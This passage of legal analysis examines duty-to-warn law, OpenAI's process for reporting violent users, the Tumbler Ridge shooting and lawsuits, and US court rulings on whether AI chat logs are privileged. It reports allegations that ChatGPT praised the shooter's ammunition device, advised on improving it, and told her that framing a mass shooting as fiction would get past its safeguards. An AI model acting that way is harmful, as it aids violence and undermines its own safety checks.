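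Edwards's data covered homicides in general and did not show whether the killers had seen a therapist, avoided one or held something back. States also did not adopt these duties at random. Judges often created them when ruling on lawsuits over killings, and crime in the 1980s and 1990s rose and fell at different times in different places. If violence was already rising faster in the states that adopted a duty, the estimated effect could reflect that trend rather than the law. Economists have since found that fixed-effects comparisons can mislead when places adopt a law in different years and its effect changes over time. The study is a good reason not to assume that mandatory warnings save lives, but it is weak evidence that they cause as many deaths as Edwards estimated.

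### Warning a victim and testifying against a patient

Suppose a patient tells his therapist that he is going to shoot his brother. The next day the therapist phones the brother to warn him, and the police arrest the patient. Six months later, prosecutors charge the patient with making a threat and call the therapist to testify about it. The warning raises a question about the duty of confidentiality, and the testimony raises one about privilege. A therapist can be free to give the warning and still have to keep silent at the trial, though people often treat the two questions as one.

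The *Tarasoff* majority itself mixed privilege with the duty of confidentiality. To show that safety outweighed secrecy, it cited a Californian rule that removes the privilege when a patient is dangerous and disclosure of a communication is necessary to prevent the harm. Clark objected that the rule governed evidence in court, where a judge supervises the disclosure, and did not authorise private warnings. The majority answered that the legislature had at least shown how it ranked the two interests.

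In *Jaffee*, the U.S. Supreme Court left most limits of the federal privilege for later cases, but it said in footnote 19 that the privilege would have to give way if only a disclosure by the therapist could avert a serious threat of harm to the patient or someone else. The Court did not explain whether it meant a warning at the time or testimony afterwards, and federal appeals courts have disagreed on which it meant.

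In *United States v. Glass* (1998), a man in a mental hospital told his psychotherapist that he wanted to shoot President Clinton. Prosecutors charged him with threatening the president and wanted to use the statement as evidence. The Tenth Circuit appeals court used the footnote as the test for whether they could. It told the trial judge to determine whether the threat was serious when Glass made it and whether disclosing it was the only way to avert the harm.

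The Sixth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Hayes* (2000). Hayes, a postal worker, had told therapists that he wanted to kill his supervisor. One of them warned her, and prosecutors charged him with threatening a federal official. The court accepted that therapists may have to warn people, but held that this duty did not entitle the government to the therapists' testimony. Testimony at a later trial usually adds little to the protection that the warning already gave. Patients who know that a threat may lead to a warning might still ask for help with violent thoughts, but they have much more reason to keep quiet if it may also send them to prison. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, agreed in *United States v. Chase* (2003), though it upheld Chase's conviction for threatening FBI agents because it considered the error in admitting his psychiatrist's testimony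 harmless.

*Hayes* seems right for most cases. It is weakest when the patient is still dangerous and only the therapist can testify against him, because a conviction might then be what protects the victim. A hearing on whether to commit the patient to a hospital would usually be a better place for that testimony, since the hearing concerns the danger he presents now.

This distinction does not help users of AI assistants, because they have no privilege. A company may now report a threat, and prosecutors can later use the chat log. A legislature that created a privilege could follow *Hayes* and let companies warn the police while keeping the conversation out of a prosecution for the threat itself. It would have to say so clearly, because another appeals court reasoned differently in *United States v. Auster* (2008). Auster's therapists had told him that they would pass on his threats, so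 the court held that the threats were not confidential and therefore not privileged. On that reasoning, a notice in an assistant's terms of service could remove the protection for any threat a user typed.

### How OpenAI decides whom to report

No statute required OpenAI to read conversations for signs of violence, but the company already did so. OpenAI explained in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that it sent conversations to a small review team when it detected users planning to harm others. If reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", the company might tell the police. It did not refer users to the police if they were at risk only of harming themselves, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private. Al-Sibai reported in the magazine *Futurism* that many users were furious to learn that anyone was reading their conversations.

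The process has several stages, which OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out:

1. Software scans what users write and how they behave. The tools include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models and lists of blocked terms.
2. Trained staff look at what the software has flagged, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on.
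3. A more detailed investigation follows if the case shows signs of serious real-world harm. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
4. The company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

When the police request data, OpenAI (2026) follows a separate policy on government requests, which normally requires a warrant or its equivalent for the content of conversations. The company makes an exception if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the data is necessary to prevent the harm. An officer requesting emergency disclosure must describe the emergency, specify the records, and explain why there is no time to get legal process. OpenAI usually tells users about government demands before complying, but might not in an emergency.

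The emergency rule can help the police find a person they are already looking for, but it doesn't help with a user whom only the company has noticed. Whether the police learn about that user depends on the company's decision to refer the case to them.

### What OpenAI had seen before Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, eighteen-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself.

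OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier. Its software detected her account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral to the police. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to Canadian ministers, Owen and Hayes (2026) wrote that the software had flagged her conversations several times and that employees had debated whether to contact the police.

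After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who came back, but it discovered the account only after the police had released her name. Similarly, when a therapist stops seeing a frightening patient, the patient is no less dangerous, but the therapist no longer hears about the danger.

OpenAI's threshold was stricter than the one in *Tarasoff*, where the Californian court required a serious danger but not an imminent one. Poddar made his threat about two months before the killing, while Tarasoff was still in Brazil. A reviewer who required an imminent threat might not have reported him either.

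It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have breached a duty like Moore's. It probably would not have under Mosk's narrower version, because its reviewers never concluded that she was about to attack anyone. The majority's version also covers a danger that a competent professional should have recognised. A court can judge a psychotherapist by the standards of the profession, but nobody has settled what a competent reviewer of chat logs should recognise.

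### Canada's response and the lawsuits

O'Leary's letter came two days after Solomon and other ministers met OpenAI. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*, the ministers left that meeting disappointed, and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria some months earlier. Reviewers could now refer a user if there might be a risk of imminent violence, even if the user had not discussed a target, a method and a time. She said the company would report Van Rootselaar's first account under these criteria if it found the account today. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of returning users.

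Solomon also asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). He later announced that the company would do this and send any serious cases to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but a spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

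In June the federal government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and set up crisis protocols for cases involving suicide, self-harm or violence. A safety advocate quoted in The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) thought its effectiveness would depend on how the government worked out the details. British Columbia welcomed the bill, but it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

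The province then sued OpenAI in California in September, joining survivors and bereaved families. One count, in Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*, put the number of claims against the company and its head, Sam Altman, at thirty-seven. British Columbia argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That may be true, but the plaintiffs will have to show what the police would have done, and in 1969 the police let Poddar go after Moore called them.

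The lawsuits also accuse OpenAI of making the shooter worse, which nobody accused Moore of doing to his patient. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises two *Mother Jones* articles that quoted unnamed sources. The articles reported that ChatGPT called an ammunition device the shooter had made "super cute", later advised her on improving it, and told her she could get around its safeguards by presenting a mass shooting as fiction. If the logs confirm this, the plaintiffs may not need a duty like the one in *Tarasoff*, because courts have long held people responsible for harm they help to cause.

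OpenAI opposed unsealing the logs. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release, except for conversations about making weapons and explosives and some other narrow redactions. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, but the province opposed sealing, and no one there had asserted a privacy interest. OpenAI also had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a U.S. federal law that limits when companies can disclose users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT.

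In *Tarasoff*, the therapists' notes could have embarrassed both the patient and the hospital, and Powelson had ordered them destroyed. OpenAI is in a similar position because the logs that would expose a user may also show what the company saw and how its product replied. A privilege for AI conversations would need to prevent a provider from using a dead user's confidentiality to defend itself. The law could allow only the user, or someone acting for the user's estate, to claim the privilege. A legislature could also add an exception for lawsuits over the provider's own conduct.

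OpenAI has also resisted Canadian requests for information. Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, complained that the company had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner asked for details of the interactions in February, opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to produce documents in September. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*).

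### False alarms among millions of users

Clark's complaint about false alarms applies more strongly to an AI company because it watches so many more people. All the numbers in the following calculation are invented for illustration.

Suppose an assistant has 100 million users, and 100 of them will carry out a serious attack in the coming year. The software flags 90 percent of the future attackers and only 0.1 percent of everyone else. Reviewers read the flagged conversations and report to police 80 percent of the flagged attackers and 1 percent of the flagged harmless users.

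| | Future attackers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Software flags | 90 | about 100,000 |
| Reviewers report to police | 72 | about 1,000 |

The software is right about one flagged user in roughly 1,100. After human review, about one report in fifteen concerns a real attacker. The general formula is

share of flags that are correct = sp / (sp + f(1 − p)),

where p is the share of people who are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous people flagged, and f is the share of harmless people flagged. When p is one in a million, even a tiny f produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

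Suppose therapists see 100,000 patients, of whom 100 are dangerous. Like the software, they recognise 90 percent of the dangerous patients, but they wrongly suspect 1 percent of the others, ten times the software's error rate. About one in twelve of their suspicions is correct (90 correct against 999 false), which is still much better than the software, because their patients are much more likely to be dangerous than the software's users.

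Suppose OpenAI's looser criteria had led the reviewers in the first example to report 90 percent of the flagged attackers and 5 percent of the flagged harmless people. They would have reported nine more attackers and about 4,000 more harmless people. But careful review can greatly reduce false reports. If reviewers reported only one in a thousand harmless flagged users, they would send about 100 false reports along with the 72 correct ones.

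Whether 1,000 false reports are too many depends on how the police respond. If an officer knocks on the door and has a polite conversation, many people would accept 1,000 such visits to stop seventy-two attacks, and the *Tarasoff* majority surely would have. A false report is much worse if armed police arrive at the home of someone in a mental-health crisis. Some of the seventy-two attacks would happen despite the reports, because the police might see nothing wrong, as they did with Poddar.

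### Therapist and company

Moore had talked to Poddar in person and could consult colleagues who had examined him. A therapist who is unsure can also ask the patient another question, look at how he reacts and see him again the next week. An AI company may have far more text from a user, but its reviewers have never met the user and often cannot check who is typing. They have to distinguish a plan from a novel, a game or a joke.

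A company can make up for some of this by keeping long records, since a pattern across many conversations may look worrying even when each message looks harmless. OpenAI has tested "safety summaries", which give ChatGPT important safety context for a conversation so that it responds better. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. That may be accurate enough to make a chatbot more careful, but a factual mistake would matter much more if reviewers relied on the summary to decide whether to call the police.

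Therapists are also accountable both for disclosing too much and for staying silent. A patient can sue a therapist who breaks confidence without good reason, the victim's family can sue one who wrongly keeps silent, and a licensing board can discipline either. An AI company sets its own threshold for calling the police and can change it without anyone's approval. OpenAI lets users appeal bans, but an appeal cannot undo a police visit. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are trying to make silence grounds for liability. If they succeed and nobody can sue over a careless report, companies will have an incentive to report whenever they are in doubt, which is what worried Clark.

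### Whether the law should require reports

The argument for a reporting duty is that companies have already taken on the role of deciding when to warn the police. OpenAI reads flagged conversations, judges how dangerous the users are and sometimes calls the police. A duty would replace a company's private threshold for reporting with a public one that courts could examine, and it would apply equally to companies that would rather not know about threats. Employees who disagreed about a case like Van Rootselaar's would have a legal standard to argue from. The relational rationale also supports a duty, because confidants who owe duties to clients or patients often owe limited duties to the people those clients or patients threaten. A company that wants its conversations treated like therapy has little basis for objecting to a therapist's obligations.

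But *Tarasoff* required therapists to act on what they learned by treating someone, not to search for threats. Moore heard Poddar's threat because Poddar came to him for help. A company that scans all its users examines the conversations of millions of people it has no reason to suspect. A dignitary theorist would see this as closer to opening everyone's mail than to a therapist's judgment about one patient, and would count it as a wrong to each of those people even if no human ever reads what they wrote.

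The effect on candour may also differ. A therapy patient who keeps quiet out of fear loses treatment that probably works, whereas a chatbot user who keeps quiet may lose very little, or may even be safer, if the *Mother Jones* articles are right about what ChatGPT said to Van Rootselaar. Yet some people with violent thoughts will tell an assistant because they are too ashamed to tell anyone else, and a good reply could direct them to a crisis line or a doctor. Mengyi Xu, a lawyer at Anthropic, described safety and privacy as one of the "hardest questions that we have to grapple with" (Whitford, 2026, *Counsel for Anthropic, OpenAI flag privacy tradeoffs in AI safety*).

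A legislature could require AI companies to report dangerous users without requiring them to scan conversations. American law already requires online services to report the images of child sexual abuse they find, but not to look for them. A similar rule for violence could apply once a trained reviewer had concluded that a user posed a serious threat to others, which is roughly Mosk's version of the duty. Companies would not have to scan or report ordinary conversations, and the law could protect companies that reported in good faith while letting users sue over reckless reports.

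However, a company could avoid the duty by reviewing fewer conversations, or by building a system whose conversations it cannot read. Requiring companies to scan private conversations would prevent this, but in the United States it might make them agents of the government, whose searches have to satisfy the Constitution. Because so few users are dangerous, a duty to report what reviewers have already found is much easier to defend than a duty to search everyone.

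## United States v. Heppner (2026) and the courts that ruled differently

The first American courts to decide whether conversations with an AI assistant can be kept out of evidence heard cases about legal rather than personal conversations. The users had asked an assistant for help with their own cases, then claimed the protections that normally cover a lawyer's advice and preparation. Few people's confidences are of this kind, but the courts had to decide whether typing something into an assistant counts as telling someone else.

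In November 2025, FBI agents arrested Bradley Heppner, the former chairman of GWG Holdings, on charges of defrauding its investors of more than $150 million. They searched his home and seized about thirty-one documents recording his exchanges with Claude. Heppner had made the documents after he received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation. The documents outlined a defence strategy and what he might argue about the facts and the law. He had given Claude some information from his lawyers, and he later shared the results with them, but the lawyers conceded that they had not told him to use Claude.

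The defense claimed both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection, a separate rule that keeps the opposing side from obtaining material prepared for litigation. Prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until the judge ruled. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff rejected both claims and said the question appeared to be new nationwide.

### Rakoff's grounds for refusing the privilege

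To be privileged, Heppner's exchanges had to be with a lawyer, confidential and for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found that they failed at least two parts of this test, and perhaps all three.

Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff thought that was enough to defeat the claim. He quoted Robbins's argument that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", and wrote that no such relationship could exist between a user and Claude.

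Rakoff also found that the exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected their prompts and Claude's answers, used them for training, and might disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. It might disclose them in connection with a dispute even if no subpoena required it. Rakoff added in a footnote that if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had waived the privilege "just as if he had shared it with any other third party".

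Rakoff considered the purpose of the exchanges a closer question, because the lawyers said that Heppner had used Claude to talk to them. But they had not directed him to, so the question became whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself. Claude disclaims giving legal advice, and when prosecutors asked, it answered that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. This is the weakest part of the opinion, because a disclaimer shows what Anthropic was willing to promise rather than what Heppner wanted, and a man who asks for arguments against an expected indictment plainly wants legal help. If only a lawyer's advice counts, though, this ground adds little to the first.

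Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not help Heppner either. A client cannot make an old business letter privileged by sending it to a lawyer, and Rakoff applied the same rule to Claude's output.

The judge left open the possibility that Claude might have functioned like a professional "who may act as a lawyer's agent" if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use it. That fits awkwardly with the first ground, because a lawyer's instruction would not create a trusting human relationship with Claude. The relevant relationship would be between Heppner and his lawyers, and Claude would only be helping with it.

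### Work-product protection

The U.S. Supreme Court established work-product protection in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), reasoning that people could not prepare properly for trial if their opponents could demand to see the preparation. The federal rule for civil cases now covers documents that a party or its representative prepares in anticipation of litigation. An opponent can obtain most of this material only by showing a substantial need for it and no way to get the equivalent without undue hardship. Lawyers' opinions and legal theories get nearly absolute protection.

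Work-product protection is also harder to lose than the attorney-client privilege. A client who forwards her lawyer's advice to a neighbour usually waives the privilege. If she shows the neighbour her own notes for the trial, she usually keeps work-product protection, unless the neighbour is likely to pass them to her opponent. The protection is meant to keep her opponent from exploiting her preparation, which the opponent can't do if only the neighbour sees the notes.

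Rakoff held that Heppner's documents never had work-product protection, so he did not decide whether using Claude would forfeit it. Heppner's lawyers had neither prepared the documents nor asked for them, and they conceded that the documents had affected their strategy but did not reflect it. Another judge in the same district had earlier protected material that a litigant prepared without a lawyer's direction. Rakoff disagreed because he thought the rule existed to protect lawyers' thinking.

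Roth and Wexler think Rakoff was wrong about this. The civil rule expressly mentions documents that a party prepares, and the criminal rule exempts "documents made by the defendant" from what defendants must give prosecutors before trial. Rakoff considered the criminal rule irrelevant because the FBI had found the documents with a search warrant. Roth and Wexler accept that the warrant would have been valid anyway, and that prosecutors might have shown a substantial need for the documents, but they object that neither side got to argue the point.

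But other courts have taken Rakoff's view. A federal appeals court held in 1981 that material prepared by a client could not be work product. In 2017 a federal judge in Alabama followed similar precedent and refused to protect notes that a defendant had emailed to himself about what to ask his lawyers. Heppner might have lost in those courts even if he had written his material without AI.

### Four rulings for the user

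On the day Rakoff announced his decision, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected a litigant's use of ChatGPT. By early June, there had been three more rulings for users.

| Ruling | User | What the other side wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco* (federal court, Michigan, February 10) | A woman representing herself in an employment case | Material about her use of AI | Protected |
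| *Morgan v. V2X* (federal court, Colorado, March 30) | A man representing himself in an employment case | The name of his AI tool | He had to name it, but his AI-assisted preparation could be protected |
| *Tate Group v. Legacy* (Texas Business Court, June 3) | A company with lawyers | ChatGPT conversations it had withheld | Protected, apart from some pages |
| *Assini v. Hayward* (New York trial court, June 4) | A man representing himself in a business dispute | His prompts and ChatGPT's answers, from OpenAI | Subpoena quashed |

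In *Warner*, Judge Anthony Patti called AI programs "tools, not persons, even if they may have administrators somewhere in the background", so using ChatGPT did not disclose anything to an adversary. Patti thought the opposite rule would destroy work-product protection almost everywhere that people now write documents.

*Morgan* is a weaker precedent than it looks. Roth and Wexler point out that the defendant had asked only for the name of the AI program, so the judge arguably did not need to decide whether the plaintiff's exchanges were work product. The company wanted to know whether its confidential documents would be safe with the program. In response, Judge Braswell barred the parties from putting confidential material into any AI tool unless the provider's contract prohibited it from training on the material or disclosing it. The New York City Bar Association notes that consumer accounts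 commonly lack such terms, so a person who can afford only a free account may have his own thoughts protected but be unable to use the assistant on confidential evidence.

*Tate* extended the protection to a litigant with lawyers. Texas's rule covers material prepared "by or for a party", which made it easy for Judge Grant Dorfman to reject the argument that a non-lawyer's chats did not qualify. He read the withheld conversations privately before ruling. The law firm Foley & Lardner reports that he ordered the company to release some pages that were not real preparation for the case, and to identify all the discovery material it had shared with ChatGPT.

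In *Assini v Hayward*, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for everything John Recchio had used to draft his court filings, along with any prompt that mentioned them, their company or the dispute. Fischer (2026) found the reasoning in *Morgan* persuasive and quashed the subpoena. She noted that New York's protection gives way to a substantial need, but did not discuss whether the plaintiffs had one. She also warned Recchio that his use of AI was frustrating the litigation and that he could face sanctions if he broke the court's rules on it.

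### How far the rulings conflict

Rakoff's discussion of Anthropic's terms in *Heppner* concerned attorney-client privilege. Foley & Lardner, however, read *Heppner* as holding that sharing material with AI waives work-product protection, and they describe *Tate* as expressly rejecting it. None of the four parties who won later cases established that attorney-client privilege covered a conversation with an assistant, and three of them had no lawyer.

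Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) say in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* that all four civil decisions distinguish *Heppner* because it was a criminal case in which the defendant acted without his lawyers' knowledge. That cannot be quite right about *Warner*, which came out a week before Rakoff's written opinion. The claim also understates two disagreements. Rakoff thought that a party's own preparation was not work product unless a lawyer had asked for it, but the civil courts did not require a lawyer at all. He also thought that a provider's standard terms left users with no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. Braswell accepted that providers collect and train on what users type, but still found it "entirely reasonable for a person to expect some privacy and confidentiality". Fischer quoted that sentence with approval.

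Protection can therefore depend on the court, but the facts that matter most are fairly clear. Someone preparing her own civil case has a good claim to protection, while a criminal defendant who consults an assistant without telling his lawyer has a poor one, at least in Rakoff's district.

Prosecutors in the same district soon obtained a warrant for the ChatGPT records of Richard Kim, the former head of the company Zero Edge, whom they had charged with misusing investors' money. Lee (2026), in *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*, reported that Kim's lawyers tried to block the demand on June 15, arguing that the records would reveal the substance of his conversations with them. Judge Lorna Schofield told OpenAI to wait, but rejected the challenge a week later.

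Kim's chats may still be protected. As Roth and Wexler explain, courts have consistently refused to let customers use a privilege to stop this kind of warrant in advance. The government can seize the records, and the court can then have someone outside the prosecution team remove whatever is privileged. Recchio was able to stop OpenAI from producing anything because his opponents had only a subpoena.

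An appeals court may still review Rakoff's ruling. A jury convicted Heppner on four counts in May. Kelly (2026), in *GWG’s Heppner hires Puff Daddy’s attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*, reported in October that the court had postponed Heppner's sentencing without setting a new date and that he planned to appeal. Even if he challenges the ruling, the appeals court could avoid deciding whether it was correct by finding that the documents made no difference to the verdict.

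### The Kovel necessity test

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) argue in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* that, under Rakoff's reasoning, a defendant who used an AI translator would lose the attorney-client privilege. This is a good test of the opinion because courts decided long ago that using a human translator does not forfeit the privilege.

In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court considered whether the privilege could cover what a client told an accountant who was helping a lawyer. Judge Henry Friendly compared the accountant to an interpreter, because accounts can be as unintelligible to a lawyer as a foreign language. A client who shares no language with a lawyer has to speak through an interpreter, and the privilege would be useless if the interpreter's presence destroyed it. Friendly held that the privilege could survive if the third person's help was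 "necessary, or at least highly useful" for the client to consult the lawyer effectively.

Friendly saw no significant difference between a lawyer who sends the client to an interpreter and a client who brings one along. Roth and Wexler base their argument on this. They would ask whether the client needed the assistant to get help from the lawyer, whoever had the idea of using it. Commentators often assume instead that the lawyer has to choose or direct the helper, as Rakoff did when he discussed what might have happened if Heppner's lawyers had sent him to Claude.

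Suppose a man has twenty minutes with his public defender. The night before they meet, he uses a chatbot to put two years of events in order and find out which might matter. He could ask the court to protect that exchange and support his claim with a statement from the lawyer. If he used the chatbot only for a second opinion on advice he had already received, his claim would probably fail. Roth and Wexler concede that Heppner's claim might have failed too.

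One difficulty with their test, which they recognise, is that an interpreter supplies a skill the lawyer lacks, while the chatbot mainly saves the public defender time. They answer that the two are not really distinct, since a lawyer with unlimited time could also learn the language. By that reasoning, almost any labour-saving help would count as necessary. One federal appeals court requires the helper to be "nearly indispensable" and says that convenience is not enough. The court that decided *Kovel* has also refused to protect a conversation even though it significantly assisted a lawyer. A judge who follows those decisions might protect the translation but not most of what clients ask a chatbot.

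### Tool or third party

Many critics of *Heppner* argue more simply that Claude is software and nobody can confide in software. Bridget McCormack and Shlomo Klapper, whose commentary the New York City Bar Association discusses, say that Rakoff treated Claude as a person and then, predictably, found that it was not a lawyer. They would start with the information Heppner typed in and, if it was already privileged, ask whether processing it with software waived the privilege, which nobody thinks happens with a word processor.

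This argument can protect what a lawyer told Heppner, but not everything Heppner told Claude. Roth and Wexler imagine a client who tells his lawyer that he robbed a bank, then writes in his diary that night that he robbed it and told his lawyer. The diary does not waive the privilege for the conversation, so the prosecution still cannot question the lawyer about it. But if the police find the diary, they can use the confession in it. The diary is not privileged just because it is a tool. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* uses a similar comparison to defend Rakoff, calling Heppner's chats no more privileged than a Google search.

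Unlike a diary, a client's notes for a meeting with a lawyer can be privileged, and courts have protected such notes even when the client kept them in Google Docs. Roth and Wexler doubt that a chatbot is comparable to Google Docs. People use Google Docs to record their thoughts, but they also use chatbots to learn things they don't know, as they would by consulting an expert. It would be odd to make a client show that consulting a human expert was necessary but not require the same for a chatbot.

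The New York City Bar Association has a stronger objection to the part of *Heppner* about confidentiality. Email and cloud-storage companies also reserve broad rights to process what customers store with them, and they disclose it when the law requires. If such terms defeated confidentiality, a client who emailed a lawyer from an ordinary account would have no privilege, yet professional authorities have long let lawyers use these services with reasonable precautions. The association adds that companies publish privacy policies largely because consumer law requires them to describe their practices. A user who accepts that a court might order disclosure has not agreed to make the information public.

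Some of Anthropic's terms went beyond what the law might compel and covered training and voluntary disclosure in disputes. The New York City Bar Association also admits that email may be an imperfect comparison, because an assistant's purpose is to work on what the user writes. But that alone does not make the content more available to an opponent. The association would look at practical exposure. Sharing a secret with an outsider normally destroys confidentiality because the outsider can repeat it, testify about it or hand over a record of it. Software that computes an answer and keeps nothing creates little of that danger.

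Most consumer assistants do keep some record of conversations, and people may read it. OpenAI's staff review some conversations for signs of violence, as they did with Jesse Van Rootselaar's. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. If they prove it, Patti's "administrators somewhere in the background" are more involved than he supposed, although a user who was misled about them could still say that she meant her words to be private.

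An assistant can be a tool while the company behind it is a third party. Courts would do better to ask who can read a conversation, for what purposes, and whether the user had reason to know. The answers may differ between a free account whose provider trains on conversations and a business account whose provider deletes them immediately. Rakoff considered only a consumer product, and the New York City Bar Association wrote in June that no court had yet decided whether stronger contractual terms would change the result.

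Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, describes a December ruling in a Kansas trademark case. Airbnb had given confidential files to Alan Tillman, who was representing himself. The court's protective order required him to certify certain safeguards in writing before submitting such files to an AI tool. Tillman did not do this before letting a coding agent connected to his ChatGPT account open the files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing and that the files never left his computer. The judge ruled that giving the agent access was enough to violate the order. The ruling is consistent with *Morgan*, because a litigant can have a right to keep his own preparation private without having a right to share his opponent's secrets.

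### The third-party doctrine

Rakoff's view that people give up their privacy when they hand information to a company has a parallel in constitutional law. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, but under the *third-party doctrine* people have no constitutional expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine in *United States v. Miller* (1976) to a customer's bank records and in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) to the telephone numbers a person dials. The police could therefore get such records without a warrant.

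The doctrine became harder to defend once companies' computers held records of people's everyday lives. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to make an email provider hand over the contents of a customer's emails, even though the customer has agreed to terms that give the provider access. The Supreme Court limited the doctrine further in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned mobile phone location records. The Court said that these records are extraordinarily revealing and that people hardly volunteer them, because phones create them automatically and are nearly indispensable.

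Braswell drew on both cases in *Morgan* when she asked whether everyone with a Gmail account had given up all rights to privacy. The New York City Bar Association expects courts, as they come to understand assistants, to treat them the same way. The analogy is partly reasonable. A chat log can reveal more than a list of phone calls, and may reveal more than a year of someone's movements. But typing a secret into an assistant is more deliberate than carrying a phone, and most people can still get through the day without doing it.

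The association also calls these constitutional cases a floor below which the protection of privileges should never fall. That claim is less convincing, because the Fourth Amendment usually governs what the government must do before it searches, while a privilege limits what it may use even after a lawful search. The FBI had a warrant for Heppner's home, so even the most generous reading of *Carpenter* would not have kept his documents out of court. The Fourth Amendment also does not normally stop a private opponent, such as a husband in a divorce, from demanding messages in discovery. The cases are still evidence against Rakoff's premise. If people can reasonably expect privacy in an email that passes through Google, a company's involvement alone does not show that they expected none when using an assistant.

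### Confidences with no lawsuit in view

Suppose a woman tells an assistant in March that she drinks because her marriage is miserable. In June, she is representing herself in a divorce and asks it to help her organise the family's finances for the hearing. Under *Warner* and *Assini*, she would have a good argument for keeping the June conversation from her husband's lawyer. Those rulings would not protect the March conversation, although it is much more private.

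Work-product protection applies only if she expected litigation when she wrote, and a vague possibility of a lawsuit is not enough. New York requires the material to have been prepared solely for litigation, so even a June conversation that moved between the bank accounts and her drinking could fail that test. A judge might have to go through it page by page, as Dorfman did. The March conversation would also fail the Kovel test, because she was not trying to consult a lawyer. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats were not preparation for a lawsuit.

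The rulings in users' favour therefore do little for the people whose private conversations with chatbots became public in court, as described in a *Washington Post* report that Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) summarises. Work-product protection rests on fairness between opponents, so a court that protects a litigant's strategy has not accepted any of the three rationales for protecting a confidence.

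The disagreement over confidentiality matters more to someone like the woman in March. Every traditional privilege requires the speaker to have expected privacy. If Braswell is right, a user can meet that requirement despite a provider's standard terms, but would still have to show that the conversation deserves a privilege. If Rakoff is right, most conversations on consumer accounts fail the requirement, and even a new privilege for them might protect almost nobody. A legislature that wanted such a privilege would have to state that accepting a provider's terms does not defeat it. Existing law offers some support for this rule, since it requires people to take reasonable steps to keep a secret but does not, as Roth and Wexler put it, burden them with "the technical fine print of an online service".

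Rakoff's remark about lawyers who direct their clients to use Claude may also be useful outside legal work. A therapist might ask a patient to describe each panic attack to an assistant between sessions and bring the record to the next one. By analogy with *Kovel*, a court could treat the assistant as part of the therapy and apply the privilege from *Jaffee*. The argument would be strongest if the therapist had chosen a service with firm limits on who could read the record. But it would protect only people who have a therapist.

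## Twenty million conversations: the New York Times lawsuit against OpenAI

Bradley Heppner and John Recchio were in court to argue over their own conversations. The copyright lawsuits against OpenAI have put millions of users' conversations in dispute, and almost none of those users are parties.

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, accusing it of copying millions of articles to train its models. Other publishers and a group of authors have similar cases before the same federal court in Manhattan. One question is how often ChatGPT repeated the plaintiffs' text in its answers. The chat logs could show that, but OpenAI was deleting some of them.

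### The order to keep deleted chats

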